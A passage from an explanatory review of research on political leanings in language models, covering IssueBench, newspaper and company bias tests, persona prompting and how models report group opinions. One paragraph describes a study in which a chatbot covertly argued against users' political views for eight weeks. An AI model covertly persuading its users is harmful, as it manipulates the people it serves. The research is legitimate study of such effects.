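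Finally, they dropped the options and asked the two models to write a blog post or an opinion piece on each statement, or to speak about it on a podcast. These prompts still demanded a clear stance, so that the results would be comparable. GPT-3.5 reversed its majority answer on 19 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 23, always from agreeing to disagreeing. On the map, most of these reversals counted as moves to the right on economics and towards the libertarian end on social questions. Because the reversals all went one way, a tendency to agree with listed options, or to disagree in prose, is at least as likely an explanation as a change of ideology. Either tendency would also move a model on the map, in a direction that depends on how the quiz words its statements.

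Free text was not fully stable either. Mistral took both sides of 10 statements across the ten writing prompts, and GPT-3.5 took both sides of 13. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend limiting claims to the setting tested and choosing settings that resemble real use. Their paraphrase and free-text results come from two models that are now old, and they expected later training to make answers more stable. But refusals by Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that forcing an answer is still an issue for newer models.

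### Scoring the texts that users ask for

Several of the same researchers then built *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), a test based on real requests. People often ask chatbots to write things for them, and an essay about AI regulation may take a side even if the user didn't ask for the model's opinion. The researchers started with 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots, filtered them for political content, grouped similar ones and identified 212 issues. They made 3,916 templates from the requests for help with writing by replacing the subject with a blank and removing any slant. They kept everything else, including spelling mistakes such as "poeem".

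Each issue comes in three versions, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining every version with every template gives 2.49 million prompts. The researchers sampled 1,000 templates, which left 636,000 prompts, and collected five replies to each from eight models that were current in November 2024. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, also sorted every text, including its own, into one of five classes from "only pro" to "only con", or marked it as a refusal. On 500 human-labelled texts, it sometimes confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never classified a favourable text as hostile.

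IssueBench uses the neutral version of each issue to find a model's default stance. It counts a model as having one if at least half of its texts on the issue fall into the same class. All eight models had a default stance on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212. It was balanced on 69, favourable on 67 and hostile on 44. Nearly everyone would want some of the hostile stances, such as those on domestic violence and the Holocaust. The model was reliably balanced on the ethics of abortion, but not on every issue that divides Americans. It consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and of cutting carbon emissions.

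For 20 of the issues, the researchers could compare the texts with the votes of self-identified Democrats and Republicans on iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer political questions. They subtracted the share against from the share in favour, which gives a scale from −1 to 1. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues, with an average distance of about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On some issues, the models' scores fell outside the range between the two parties. For example, Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty (−0.04), while the models scored between −0.51 and −0.47. The 20 issues may not represent US politics as a whole. The scale also doesn't distinguish a model that always writes balanced texts from a party split evenly between strong supporters and strong opponents, because both score 0.

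Switching to another model would have made little difference to a user. The stances of the two least similar models were only 0.02 apart on average by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The clearest exceptions were two issues in Chinese politics. Qwen 2.5 72B, the only Chinese model in that comparison, mostly wrote favourably about China's political system, while the others were more negative.

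### Short answers to political questions

IssueBench relies on a model to decide which side a text takes. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had the public judge instead. They asked 24 models questions on 30 political topics and showed 10,007 Americans the answers in pairs, without the models' names. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were biased towards Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant and, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), made Republicans modestly more interested in using the models. Readers may mistake an accurate but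 unwelcome fact for bias, so perceived slant can differ from actual slant. But such mistakes can't easily explain why Democrats saw a lean towards their own side.

*The Washington Post* reused these questions in June 2026 with newer models. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes the method. Each model received a system prompt that limited it to 30 words and forbade the first person. A reporter then read each answer and marked whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results by model version:

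| Model | Developer | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers, and Claude in the other 57%. GPT-5.5 gave a purely right-leaning answer once. It also endorsed abolishing the electoral college, the body that formally chooses the US president, and replacing private health insurance with a single public payer. Grok gave more purely right-leaning answers than any other model, including one on transgender rights, but it gave purely left-leaning answers more often.

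Arya's result in the *Post*'s test is the most surprising, because half of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments, while in the Brookings test it gave conservative answers to almost every question. Gab may have changed the model in between, and the questions were different. But Gab's training may also have changed which option Arya picks in a quiz much more than it changed what Arya writes. Gemini's behavior also differed between the tests, since it refused to fill in a quiz but readily set out both sides of a question in a sentence or two.

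The 30-word limit is the weakest part of the *Post*'s method. The academic study used the same system prompt but allowed longer answers. Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use Claude, which generally has more room for context. OpenAI could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. The limit forces a model to leave things out, but Gemini's answers show that 30 words are enough for one argument on each side. The test therefore shows which side's arguments a model includes when space is short, and a longer answer by the same model might well include the other side.

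The coding seems solid. The *Post* repeated every question five times and had a model, gpt-oss-20b, classify those answers. The model's classifications matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the balance of left and right stayed about the same. It is harder to say what the balance should be. The Decoder objects that right-leaning positions on some of the topics conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. People also disagree about whether a both-sides answer is neutral.

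### Even service and an unprompted lean

AI companies mostly test for *even-handedness*, meaning whether a model treats opposing political perspectives alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests on one topic from opposite perspectives, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and the tasks include persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the two replies. A model does badly if, for example, it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

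On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic had trained Claude to be even-handed and tested it with a system prompt that encouraged this, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. This makes GPT-5's lower score hard to interpret, although Gemini scored highest without one. As graders, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of the pairs of replies that both graded, compared with 85% agreement among human raters in a similar exercise. They differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one reply was neutral and polite but didn't do what the user had asked.

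A paired test measures how evenly a model helps two sides when asked, so it can miss a lean that appears when nobody asks for either side. For example, a model that always answers yes when asked whether the US should abolish the electoral college, but writes equally good essays for and against abolition, would get full marks for its essays and look completely one-sided in the *Post*'s test. Another model could pass the *Post*'s test by giving a balanced answer to the same question, but fail Anthropic's paired test by writing a much weaker essay for keeping the electoral college. A score of about 95% for Claude models in 2025 is therefore consistent with the *Post*'s finding that 43% of a later Claude model's answers were purely left-leaning.

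A model's default stance on an issue is nevertheless related to how it writes when asked to take a side. IssueBench measured both, because it also included requests for texts that were openly for or against each issue. GPT-4o-mini usually complied, with most of its texts taking the requested side on 167 of the 212 issues when the request was favourable and on 197 when it was hostile. But the more often it wrote purely favourable texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote purely hostile ones on request (a correlation of −0.65 across issues).

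The two tests also treat caveats differently. IssueBench counts it as a mild distortion when a user asks for a text against capitalism and the model mentions capitalism's benefits. Anthropic reports such caveats separately, as a sign that the model considers counterarguments, and Claude Opus 4.1 included them most often, in 46% of its replies. Caveats may help a student who wants to understand an issue, but a campaigner who asked for a speech will probably delete them. Fairness depends on whether the model gives both sides the same number of caveats.

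OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to measuring an unprompted lean. It covers 100 topics with five questions each, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking grades each reply from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, checking for personal political opinions, one-sided coverage, language that amplifies the user's slant, dismissal of the user's view and unjustified refusals. The older models' worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral questions produced little or no bias. Charged questions produced more, especially the liberal ones, which suggests that the asker's apparent politics affect how biased the reply is.

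These scores measure how biased a reply is but not in which direction, so a model that errs equally often to the left and to the right could score the same as one that always errs to the left. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show any sign of political bias. That figure includes replies on every subject, and OpenAI attributes it partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions, so it doesn't show how often political answers are biased. Brookings complains that OpenAI gave outsiders no way to reproduce the test. The low scores are hard to reconcile with the *Post*'s 80% for GPT-5.5, but the two tests differ in model version, answer length and grader, and outsiders can't easily check which difference matters most.

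### What a lean does to users

In a University of Washington experiment, Democrats and Republicans made political decisions with help from either ordinary ChatGPT or a version deliberately given a liberal or conservative bias. Members of both parties who used a biased version moved towards its bias. Most everyday conversations with a chatbot aren't about politics, though, and the user can change the subject.

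Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot for comparison. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

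The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. Their result is good evidence that a lean on one policy has little effect on the average user over two months. It is weaker evidence about the default leans described above, which push everyone the same way, on many issues at once and for as long as people use the model. The covert chatbot instead argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. A 1-point shift across a whole electorate could decide a close vote, although nobody has shown that a default lean produces such a shift.

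The large effect of open persuasion also fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the effect of a conversation with an AI had fallen from 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards to 1.9 when researchers contacted participants again in September 2026.

People are harder to persuade when they expect a chatbot to be biased against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT, which tried to correct an economic misconception they held. A short warning beforehand that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% and led participants to argue back more. Because ChatGPT was correcting mistakes, the warning made people less receptive to accurate information. A reputation for political bias could therefore make a chatbot less useful to the people it is thought to be biased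 against, even when it is right.

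## Asking the model to report what others think

A model that leans to one side can still help someone who wants to know what the other side thinks, if it reports those views accurately. To test this, researchers ask the model about a named group and compare its answers with a survey of that group. The same model can appear well informed or very poorly informed depending on how researchers obtain percentages from it.

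### Three ways to get percentages from a model

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three methods. For a question with options A to D and a group such as Republicans, they work like this:

- For letter probabilities, researchers ask the model to simulate one answer from a group of Republicans. They then read the probability of each option letter, which gives a log-probability distribution.
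- For a sequence, the model writes 30 simulated answers in a row, such as "ABBBAABDD…", and researchers count the letters.
- For written percentages, the model states the whole distribution itself, for example "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". This is a *verbalised distribution*.

The three methods also set the model different tasks. When it writes percentages, the model describes the group in the third person. For letter probabilities, it has to give a single answer from the group, which is closer to enactment and persona prompting. These probabilities can match the survey only if the model divides them among the answers as opinion is divided within the group. Researchers who use models in place of survey respondents, a practice called silicon sampling, assume that it does.

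### Stating the odds without following them

If a model gives the wrong percentages for Republicans, it may not know what Republicans think. Meister and colleagues ruled out this explanation by giving the model the right answer. They told it to simulate one flip of a biased coin and stated the probability of heads in the prompt. The model should have assigned that probability to the token for heads, but the probability it assigned was far off. It came much closer when it wrote out the probability or a sequence of 30 flips.

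The model probably can't sample, even though the 30 flips make it look as if it can. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o write ten separate lists of 20 outcomes for each of five tasks. The outcomes came in almost the same order every time (a rank correlation of at least 0.96), which wouldn't happen with random samples. For a fair coin, the model tended to alternate heads and tails. It was composing a list with the right proportions, which is closer to describing a distribution than to drawing from it. When the list had only one item, the model failed again.

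When researchers told GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, it chose A in all 200 separate calls. When they swapped the odds, it switched to B. In its single answers, the model used the odds only to pick the likelier option. Raising the temperature setting flattens the probabilities before the program picks a token, but can't fix this. Some tasks would need a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

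Jang and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. Given the same 70/30 odds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer in 100% of calls, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 in 99%, Llama 3.3 70B in 83% and GPT-5.4 in 77%. GPT-5.4 was close to the 70% target, but when the odds were 50/30/20 it gave the same answer in 94.5% of calls. All five models could write lists with nearly the right proportions.

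This weakness isn't inherent to next-token prediction. The base versions of three open models followed stated odds better than their instruction-tuned versions, though not well. Training can also reduce the weakness. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), Arabi, Smith and Yadav told a small Qwen model that heads had a probability of 0.005, and the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. Training that rewarded outcomes the model produced too rarely and penalized those it produced too often lowered this to 0.041. After similar training on survey questions that stated how a country's people had answered, the model's answers also matched the stated percentages much better.

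Written percentages are more accurate than samples only when the model can work them out. On problems harder than a coin flip, such as the highest number in a roll of several dice, the same small model wrote probabilities that were as wrong as its samples.

### Total variation distance and the knowledge-to-simulation gap

Meister and colleagues score each method by its *total variation distance* from the survey. If a share *y*ᵢ of the group chose option *i* and the model's distribution gives it *ŷ*ᵢ, then

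TV = ½ (|*y*₁ − *ŷ*₁| + |*y*₂ − *ŷ*₂| + … + |*y*ₙ − *ŷ*ₙ|).

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap, so lower is better, unlike with the alignment score. It ignores the order of the options, which the Wasserstein distance takes into account.

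The measure heavily penalizes a model that puts all its probability on one answer. In the earlier example, a group splits 60%, 30%, 10% and 0% over four options. A model that puts all its probability on the first option has an error of 0.40, the same as a model that gives every option 25%. Here, a model that identifies the most common answer scores no better than a uniform guess unless it also roughly estimates how many people chose other answers.

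This error was averaged over questions and groups from three sources. The first was 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, with answers from six US groups. The second was 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which countries disagreed strongly. The third was a new survey that asked 346 people how likely they were to read each of a selection of books from a *New York Times* list. The models, which are now old, received either the group's name alone or its name and its real answers to five similar questions.

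| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written percentages | 0.229 | 0.244 | 0.291 |
| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.328 | 0.318 |
| Letter probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.455 |

Guessing the same percentage for every option gave an error of 0.363. For all three models, letter probabilities had a higher error than this and written percentages had a lower one. GPT-4 was the least accurate model in the table when measured by letter probabilities but the most accurate when measured by written percentages.

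GPT-4's letter probabilities contained information about the less common answers. When the researchers flattened these probabilities afterwards, using the temperature that best fitted the human answers, the error fell from 0.550 to 0.273. The same method reduced Llama 3's error only from 0.495 to 0.469.

The *knowledge-to-simulation gap* compares the two methods that use written text:

gap = error of the sequence / error of the written percentages − 1.

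For GPT-4 this gap is 0.278 / 0.229 − 1, or 21%. It was 9% for GPT-3.5, 21% for Claude 3 Haiku, 35% for Llama 3 and 44% for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 had the smallest gap but also the least accurate written percentages of the five models, so a small gap is not necessarily good. The comparison also favours written percentages because they can be exact, while 30 answers drawn at random from the real human distribution would still have an average error of 0.115.

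Later work supports the main result. On 100 OpinionQA questions, Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's written percentages had an error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for the pooled answers of 100 simulated respondents. The written percentages were more accurate even on the 25 questions where they did worst (0.34 against 0.49). Huang, Xie and colleagues found in *BehaviorBench* (2026) that general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, still tend to underestimate how much people's answers differ.

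Meister and colleagues also had crowd workers estimate the same percentages for the OpinionQA and book questions. The workers' error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's written percentages on those two datasets. The workers are a weak benchmark, because people are poor judges of what members of the other party think, and nobody would replace a survey with such guesses. An error of 0.204 means that about a fifth of the answers are assigned to the wrong options.

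Some of this error comes from gaps in the models' knowledge, so better sampling would not remove all of it. Giving the models a group's real answers to five similar questions improved the simulated answers of every model except GPT-3.5. Without those examples, the models overestimated how keen Democrats are to read. On average, a simulated Democrat had a 25% chance of being "very likely" to read a given book, compared with 12% for a real Democrat.

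### The right shape and the right top answer

Written percentages soon became a standard measure. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) adopted them because of the results above. Liu, Kaneko and Chu, who wrote that paper, have since questioned the choice. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), they point out that a model's written percentages can closely match a country's survey results even when the option with the highest percentage is not the one the model would choose if asked for a single answer.

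They call written percentages the model's "knowledge distribution" and letter probabilities its "behavior distribution". They compared both with World Values Survey answers from 66 countries and regions, using three open models and prompts that named the country. The table gives two scores for each method. The alignment score compares whole distributions, while top-answer accuracy compares only the model's most likely option with the country's most common answer. A match scores 1, and the score falls with distance, so on a four-point scale an answer one step away scores 0.67.

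| Model | Alignment score, letters | Alignment score, written | Top-answer accuracy, letters | Top-answer accuracy, written | Same top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.765 | 0.875 | 0.799 | 0.809 | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.804 | 0.865 | 0.813 | 0.791 | 62.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.779 | 0.843 | 0.748 | 0.765 | 60.5% |

Written percentages are clearly more accurate for the whole distribution of answers. For the most common answer, they are only about as accurate, and slightly less so with Llama. Their advantage is in showing how divided people are, so they add little for a researcher who only needs a country's most common answer.

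The two methods are about equally accurate on top answers, but their top answers differ on 37% of questions. Some of these disagreements may be minor. If the written percentages are 40% for one option and 35% for the next, a small change in either would reverse their order. But a researcher who reports only the top answer to each question could publish quite different findings depending on the method.

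Written percentages are also flawed, because they spread answers too evenly across the options. Liu and colleagues measured this spread on a scale from 0, when everything is on one option, to 1, when all options are equal. Human answers averaged 0.77, while letter probabilities scored between 0.17 and 0.51 and written percentages between 0.83 and 0.87. A model that spreads its answers this evenly will tend to match any country whose people are evenly divided, which may be why OLMo's written percentages matched Mongolia better than almost any other country.

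### A mixture and what it costs

Liu and colleagues propose combining the two distributions. The mixture is

*D* = *w* × *D*(letters) + (1 − *w*) × *D*(written),

where the weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. They illustrate the two formats with a question on how important family is. The letter probabilities are 21%, 65%, 10% and 4%, and the written percentages are 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%, so the two have different top answers. With *w* = 0.2, the mixture is 36.2%, 41%, 14% and 8.8%. It now has the same top answer as the letter probabilities, while the rest still looks much like the written percentages.

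In this example any weight above about 0.10 would be enough, but the researchers need one weight for a whole dataset. They choose it by minimising

TV(*D*, *D*(written)) + λ × shortfall.

The first term keeps the mixture close to the written percentages. The shortfall is how far the option with the highest letter probability trails the leading option in the mixture. It is zero if they are the same option. A larger λ makes agreement on the top answer more important. The resulting weight on the letter probabilities ranges from 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on the book questions to 0.89 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on OpinionQA, where the mixture is nearly the same as the letter probabilities.

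Across six models and the three datasets from Meister and colleagues, written percentages had the same top answer as letter probabilities on 71.6% of questions, and the mixture did on 95.6%. But the mixture raised the average error against human answers from 0.288 to 0.338. This is an increase of about a sixth, though Liu and colleagues call it slight.

Whether the higher agreement is worth the added error depends on the purpose. The researchers subtract the error from the agreement rate, weighting them equally, so a 24-point gain in agreement outweighs a 5-point increase in error. But someone who wants to know what Mongolians think has no reason to accept a less accurate estimate so that it agrees with the model's single answers. The higher agreement is also partly built in, because the mixture includes the letter probabilities and the fitting favors matching their top answer, even when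 that answer is wrong.

The mixture does correct the spread, because it averages a distribution that is too concentrated with one that is too even. Its average difference from human answers is 0.025 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.095 for written percentages. The researchers also recommend, more convincingly, that a study scoring written percentages report how often the answer given the highest percentage is the one the model would choose.

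### Whether letter probabilities show behaviour

The name "behavior distribution" is based on an assumption about how people use a model. Liu and colleagues reason that if a program always picks the most probable token, the model will output the top letter. That holds for their prompt, which limits the answer to a single character. But a user who asks what Mongolians think about family will normally get a few paragraphs.

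The probabilities a model assigns to answer letters can predict which option it picks in a longer reply. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared an OLMo model's letter probabilities on OpinionQA with 100 answers in which the model chose an option in free-form text. The average Wasserstein distance between the two was only 0.034, so for this model, letter probabilities could replace the free-form answers and take less compute.

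The match isn't guaranteed for other models. *My Answer is C* (2024), which also used OpinionQA, reports that instruction-tuned models' first-token probabilities do not match their text answers. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives an example in which Llama 2 7B Chat's most probable first token indicates one option and its written reply chooses another. One likely reason is that a reply often doesn't start with its answer. If most of the probability is on words that open an explanation or a refusal, the small remainder on the option letters may not reliably predict the rest of the reply.

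Even a perfect match would only cover replies that pick an option. When Röttger and colleagues asked two models for opinion pieces, the models often reversed their quiz answers, so a study of the views models express in prose has to examine their prose directly.

The percentages a model writes are also behaviour. Someone who asks what share of Republicans support a policy will read those percentages, and they matter more to that person than the letter probabilities. The two distributions come from different requests, and neither directly shows what the model knows or what it generally does. "Log-probability distribution" and "verbalised distribution" are clumsier names, but they describe only how the researcher obtained the numbers.

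### Reporting what experts hold and taking a position

Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing, the benchmark from Liu and Ren, does use prose. It tests whether a model keeps other people's views apart from its own. Each item appears in one prompt that asks what "mainstream academic or expert opinion" generally holds and in another that asks for the model's "personal position". The score is the difference between the replies:

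Δ = E[φ(*M*(π₊(*q*)))] − E[φ(*M*(π₋(*q*)))].

Here *q* is an item, π₊ turns it into the personal question, π₋ turns it into the expert question, and *M* gives the model's reply. The function φ measures how much of a reply is the speaker's own stance, and E is the average over items. Because the score is a difference, a model gets zero if it never gives its opinion or if it gives its opinion as often on the expert questions as on the personal ones.

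The main choice for φ is *stance density*, the share of sentences that express a stance, which was given for GLM-5 earlier. The count leaves out filler and any sentence on which the two judging models disagree. If no sentences in the expert reply express a stance and three out of five in the personal reply do, the difference is 0.6. Counting phrases such as "I think" would be simpler but misleading, because most models took positions in 27% to 48% of their sentences under a neutral prompt but hardly ever used such phrases.

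The 104 items are 20 policy claims, 15 broad social topics, 15 choices between values, 24 textbook facts, 15 disputed empirical claims and 15 judgements about art and culture. Three more prompts ask for the model's "take", the range of existing opinions, and whether the model agrees with a user who finds the answer clear-cut. The table gives the change in stance density between the expert and personal prompts. It also gives an overall score, which adds changes in vocabulary and meaning, plus a bonus for taking the same side across prompts.

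| Model | Change in stance density | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.523 | 0.805 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.539 | 0.782 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.552 | 0.781 |
| GLM-5 | 0.393 | 0.690 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.382 | 0.619 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.365 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.225 | 0.502 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.091 | 0.399 |

All eight models expressed more of their own stance when asked for it, and took almost no stance when reporting expert opinion or listing the range of views. The top three are effectively tied, and their order depends on how the overall score weights its parts. Size doesn't explain the ranking, since Gemma, the smallest model, is among the top scorers and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores below the lighter Flash-Lite.

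Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is consistent with *The Washington Post*'s test, in which it tended to give both sides. However, it is somewhat willing to take a position. It took more of a stance when the user called the answer clear-cut than when the user politely asked for its view, as did DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Next-80B.

Liu and Ren list many limits. They have no human labels to check the judges against, and they collected only one reply per prompt, all in English and without follow-up. The part of the overall score that measures changes in meaning compares the expert reply with the neutral one instead of the personal one, which they consider a mistake. They also don't break down the results by type of item. This matters because the average includes the 24 textbook facts, on which a good model shouldn't offer a personal view even when invited, but offering one raises a model's score.

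The results also call for caution because the system prompt told every model that it was taking part in a benchmark on "epistemic role-awareness", which hints at the distinction under test. The consistency bonus treats a move from a neutral reply to a favourable one as a disagreement, although the personal prompt often invites that shift. The judges sort sentences by type but don't check whether the reported expert opinion is correct, so a model could present its own default as expert consensus and still get full marks for keeping the two apart.

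## Asking the model to answer as someone else

Researchers usually test enactment with persona prompting. A convincing persona doesn't prove that the model understands the group, because a model can produce one from little more than a stereotype. A model can also fail to play a persona convincingly even if it has the relevant knowledge.

### Three persona prompts and one score

Santurkar and colleagues wrote each persona in three ways. To get answers from a Democrat, they used these prompts:

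- An earlier survey question asks about party affiliation, and the prompt shows "Democrat" as the answer already given.
- A request for a short self-description is followed by "In politics today, I consider myself a Democrat."
- An instruction tells the model to answer as if it considered itself a Democrat.

They then calculated steerability as

steerability = average over questions of max(*A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃),

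where *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ are the alignment scores with real Democrats under the three prompts. If the prompts score 0.70, 0.75 and 0.82 on a question, that question counts as 0.82. This is generous, because the best prompt is known only after comparing the answers with the survey. The default score comes from a single prompt, so steerability could come out higher even if the personas only changed the answers at random.

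The gains were still modest. The researchers tested the models on 500 contentious questions using 22 groups, and every model except OpenAI's ada moved somewhat closer to the groups it was told to represent. But a persona usually improved the match with all groups by a similar amount, so the groups that a model matched badly by default were still matched worse than the others. These gaps were smallest for text-davinci-002, but they remained in every model.

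*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) reports an even weaker effect on World Values Survey questions. Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 4B answered each question with and without a persona made up of several demographic traits. The personas did not consistently improve the results overall. Most answers hardly changed, while a few changed a lot.

### Silicon sampling

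Researchers who want simulated survey respondents often write longer personas. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*, using data from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters. They turned each participant's race, gender, age, ideology, party and other traits into a first-person backstory, from which OpenAI's GPT-3 predicted how that person had voted. The correlation between simulated and real votes was 0.90 to 0.94 across three presidential elections. One of these, in 2020, took place after GPT-3's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the result.

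Argyle and colleagues call this ability *algorithmic fidelity* and give four criteria for it: readers can't tell the model's text from a person's, they can infer the backstory from the text, the text follows naturally from the prompt, and the links between traits, opinions and behaviour match those in human data. For the last criterion, they used Cramér's V to compare how strongly pairs of answers were associated in the real and simulated samples.

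*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a study by Kozlowski and colleagues in which GPT-3, trained on text up to October 2019, reproduced the differences between US partisans on COVID-19 policy in 84% of cases. Because the training text predated the disease, the model had to infer these differences from what it had learned about partisans.

However, votes are easy to predict from a backstory that names the person's party. GPT-3 did badly on pure independents, who lean towards neither party. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) also cites a simulation of 2024 votes in which attitudes such as party identification were the most consistently useful part of the persona.

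Their own, harder test used 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They built a persona from each participant's attributes, including country and personal values, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as that person. They then compared the models' answers with the person's own and with an estimate of the typical answer for someone with the same profile.

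| Measure | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the profile's typical answer | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Variance explained by the persona (total human variance = 1) | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Effective dimensions of the 15 answers | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

The models' answers were closer to the typical answer than real people's answers were, but they matched individuals poorly. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because even the estimated typical answer correlates at only 0.44 with individuals' answers. If Gemini tracked only the typical answer, its correlation with individuals would be about 0.59 × 0.44, or 0.26, which is close to the 0.28 in the table. Gemini seems to be describing a typical member of the group in the first person.

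The last row shows how closely the answers are related, on a scale from 1 if they all moved together to 15 if they were all unrelated. By this measure, the simulated people's opinions are too predictable from one another. Asking the same persona again added variation equal to only 12% of the human variation that the persona leaves unexplained. The models also relied heavily on whichever trait was closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers hid the most influential trait, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

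Suchecki and Florès conclude that simulated respondents can help compare broad segments of a population or try out a questionnaire, but can't stand in for individuals.

### Unusual combinations of views

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) report that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. The paper tests whether models can answer as such people.

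Each persona combined a demographic trait with a stance, such as a liberal who supports more military spending. A combination counted as unusual if people with that trait were less likely to take that stance in Pew's data. Seven models wrote 50 statements for each persona, and GPT-4 judged which side each statement supported. The table shows the percentage of statements that supported the assigned stance.

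| Topic | Stance only | Usual combination | Unusual combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

On average, the models were 9.7 percentage points less steerable towards unusual combinations of demographic trait and stance. Ignorance can't explain this, because the prompt stated the stance and the models wrote in favour of it more often when no demographic trait was given. In one example, a model was asked to write as a conservative who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, but it followed the stereotype of a conservative and called for securing the borders.

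GPT-3.5 was the most steerable of the seven models. Unusual combinations barely lowered its score on race and gender, but on politics they lowered it from 100% to 83.5%. It also wrote the least varied statements, so a model can score high on steerability and still give a narrow portrayal.

Liu, Diab and Fried found that a model's default survey answers barely predicted which side it could represent better. Models were more steerable towards the stance they had picked by default in only 51.5% of cases, about the rate expected by chance. IssueBench found a clearer link between default and requested stances, but it compared essays with essays, while Liu, Diab and Fried compared multiple-choice answers with written statements. Their models are old, but their task was easy, with only two traits per persona.

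### Groups that agree too much

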